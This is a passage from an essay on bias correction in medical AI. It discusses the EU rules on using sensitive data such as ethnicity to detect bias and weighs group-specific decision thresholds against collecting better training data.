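In the European Union, the more immediate problem is whether a developer may use data about people's groups at all. Data protection law tightly restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnicity, religion and health but not sex or age. The EU's AI Act nevertheless requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their datasets for bias and correct it, as van Bekkum (2024) discusses in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*. Providers can't easily check whether a model makes more mistakes for one ethnic group without data on people's ethnicity.

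The original Act let providers of high-risk systems use sensitive data for this purpose in exceptional cases. An amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, replaced that rule with a broader one, Article 4a, which also covers the organisations that use high-risk systems, as well as providers and users of other AI systems. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Using the data has to be strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and the organisation must also meet these conditions:

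- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits prevent reuse, and strong security measures, such as replacing names with codes, protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
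- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

Subject to these conditions, a hospital that bought its model can now use patients' ethnicity to check for a gap between ethnic groups. But no other party may see the data, so the hospital apparently can't rely on Article 4a to send the data to the vendor to retrain the model.

Article 4a's deletion requirement suits in-processing better than thresholds. A fairness penalty needs group data only during training, so the developer can delete them afterwards. With a separate threshold for each ethnic group, the hospital needs every new patient's ethnicity for as long as it uses the model. It is unclear from Article 4a whether this continuing use counts as correcting bias. Because the article is a rule about data, meeting its conditions doesn't make unequal thresholds lawful under equality law. Sweden's bowel screening thresholds differ by sex,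 which isn't a special category of data, so they avoid at least the data problem.

The permission already applies, but the obligation to look for bias in high-risk systems will apply only from 2 December 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices. The amendment's stated reason for the early start is to give providers time to prepare. The digital rights group EDRi, in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards. The conditions are as strict as before, but many more organisations can now use the permission.

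### Using both remedies

Where the law allows, a developer can often use both remedies. A hospital can lower a threshold this month and spend the next three years collecting better data. After retraining the model on the new data, it has to set the threshold again, because the scores will mean something different.

A lower threshold can also help to produce the missing data. In bowel screening, normally only people above the threshold have a colonoscopy, so a programme collects little information about the health of those just below it. When Sweden set a lower threshold for women, it also began to collect reliable diagnoses for women with readings between 40 and 80. An AI screening programme that did the same would gain verified labels for the patients whose predictions are least certain. Raising the better-off group's threshold would instead reduce the data collected, because fewer people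 would have the follow-up test.

The main objection to combining remedies is that the slower one may never happen. Once the true positive rates match, a manager may consider the problem solved and cut the budget for data collection. The model still ranks the worse-served group's patients no better than before, and that group gets more false alarms. Hardt and colleagues saw an advantage in having equalized odds worsen predictions for the better-served group, since that gives developers a reason to improve the model. Lowering only the worse-served group's threshold removes much of that pressure. Abdulrahman and Trengove recognise that their proposal doesn't address the causes of a gap and insist that work on them continue, but they don't say who would ensure that it does.

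Quick fixes could plausibly displace slower ones, but how often they do is an open question. Withholding a useful threshold to keep up pressure for a better model would be a harsh response. In the effusion example, the hospital would keep missing disease it could have found, in the hope that someone would eventually build that model.

A better safeguard is to keep the remaining problem visible by reporting each group's AUROC and false alarms alongside its detection rate. A hospital that does this can't easily mistake a threshold change for a better model. It can also approve the threshold for a fixed period and make renewal depend on progress with the data, such as how many labels radiologists have rechecked. If a learning curve shows that more scans would barely help, the hospital can spend the money on a better test instead.
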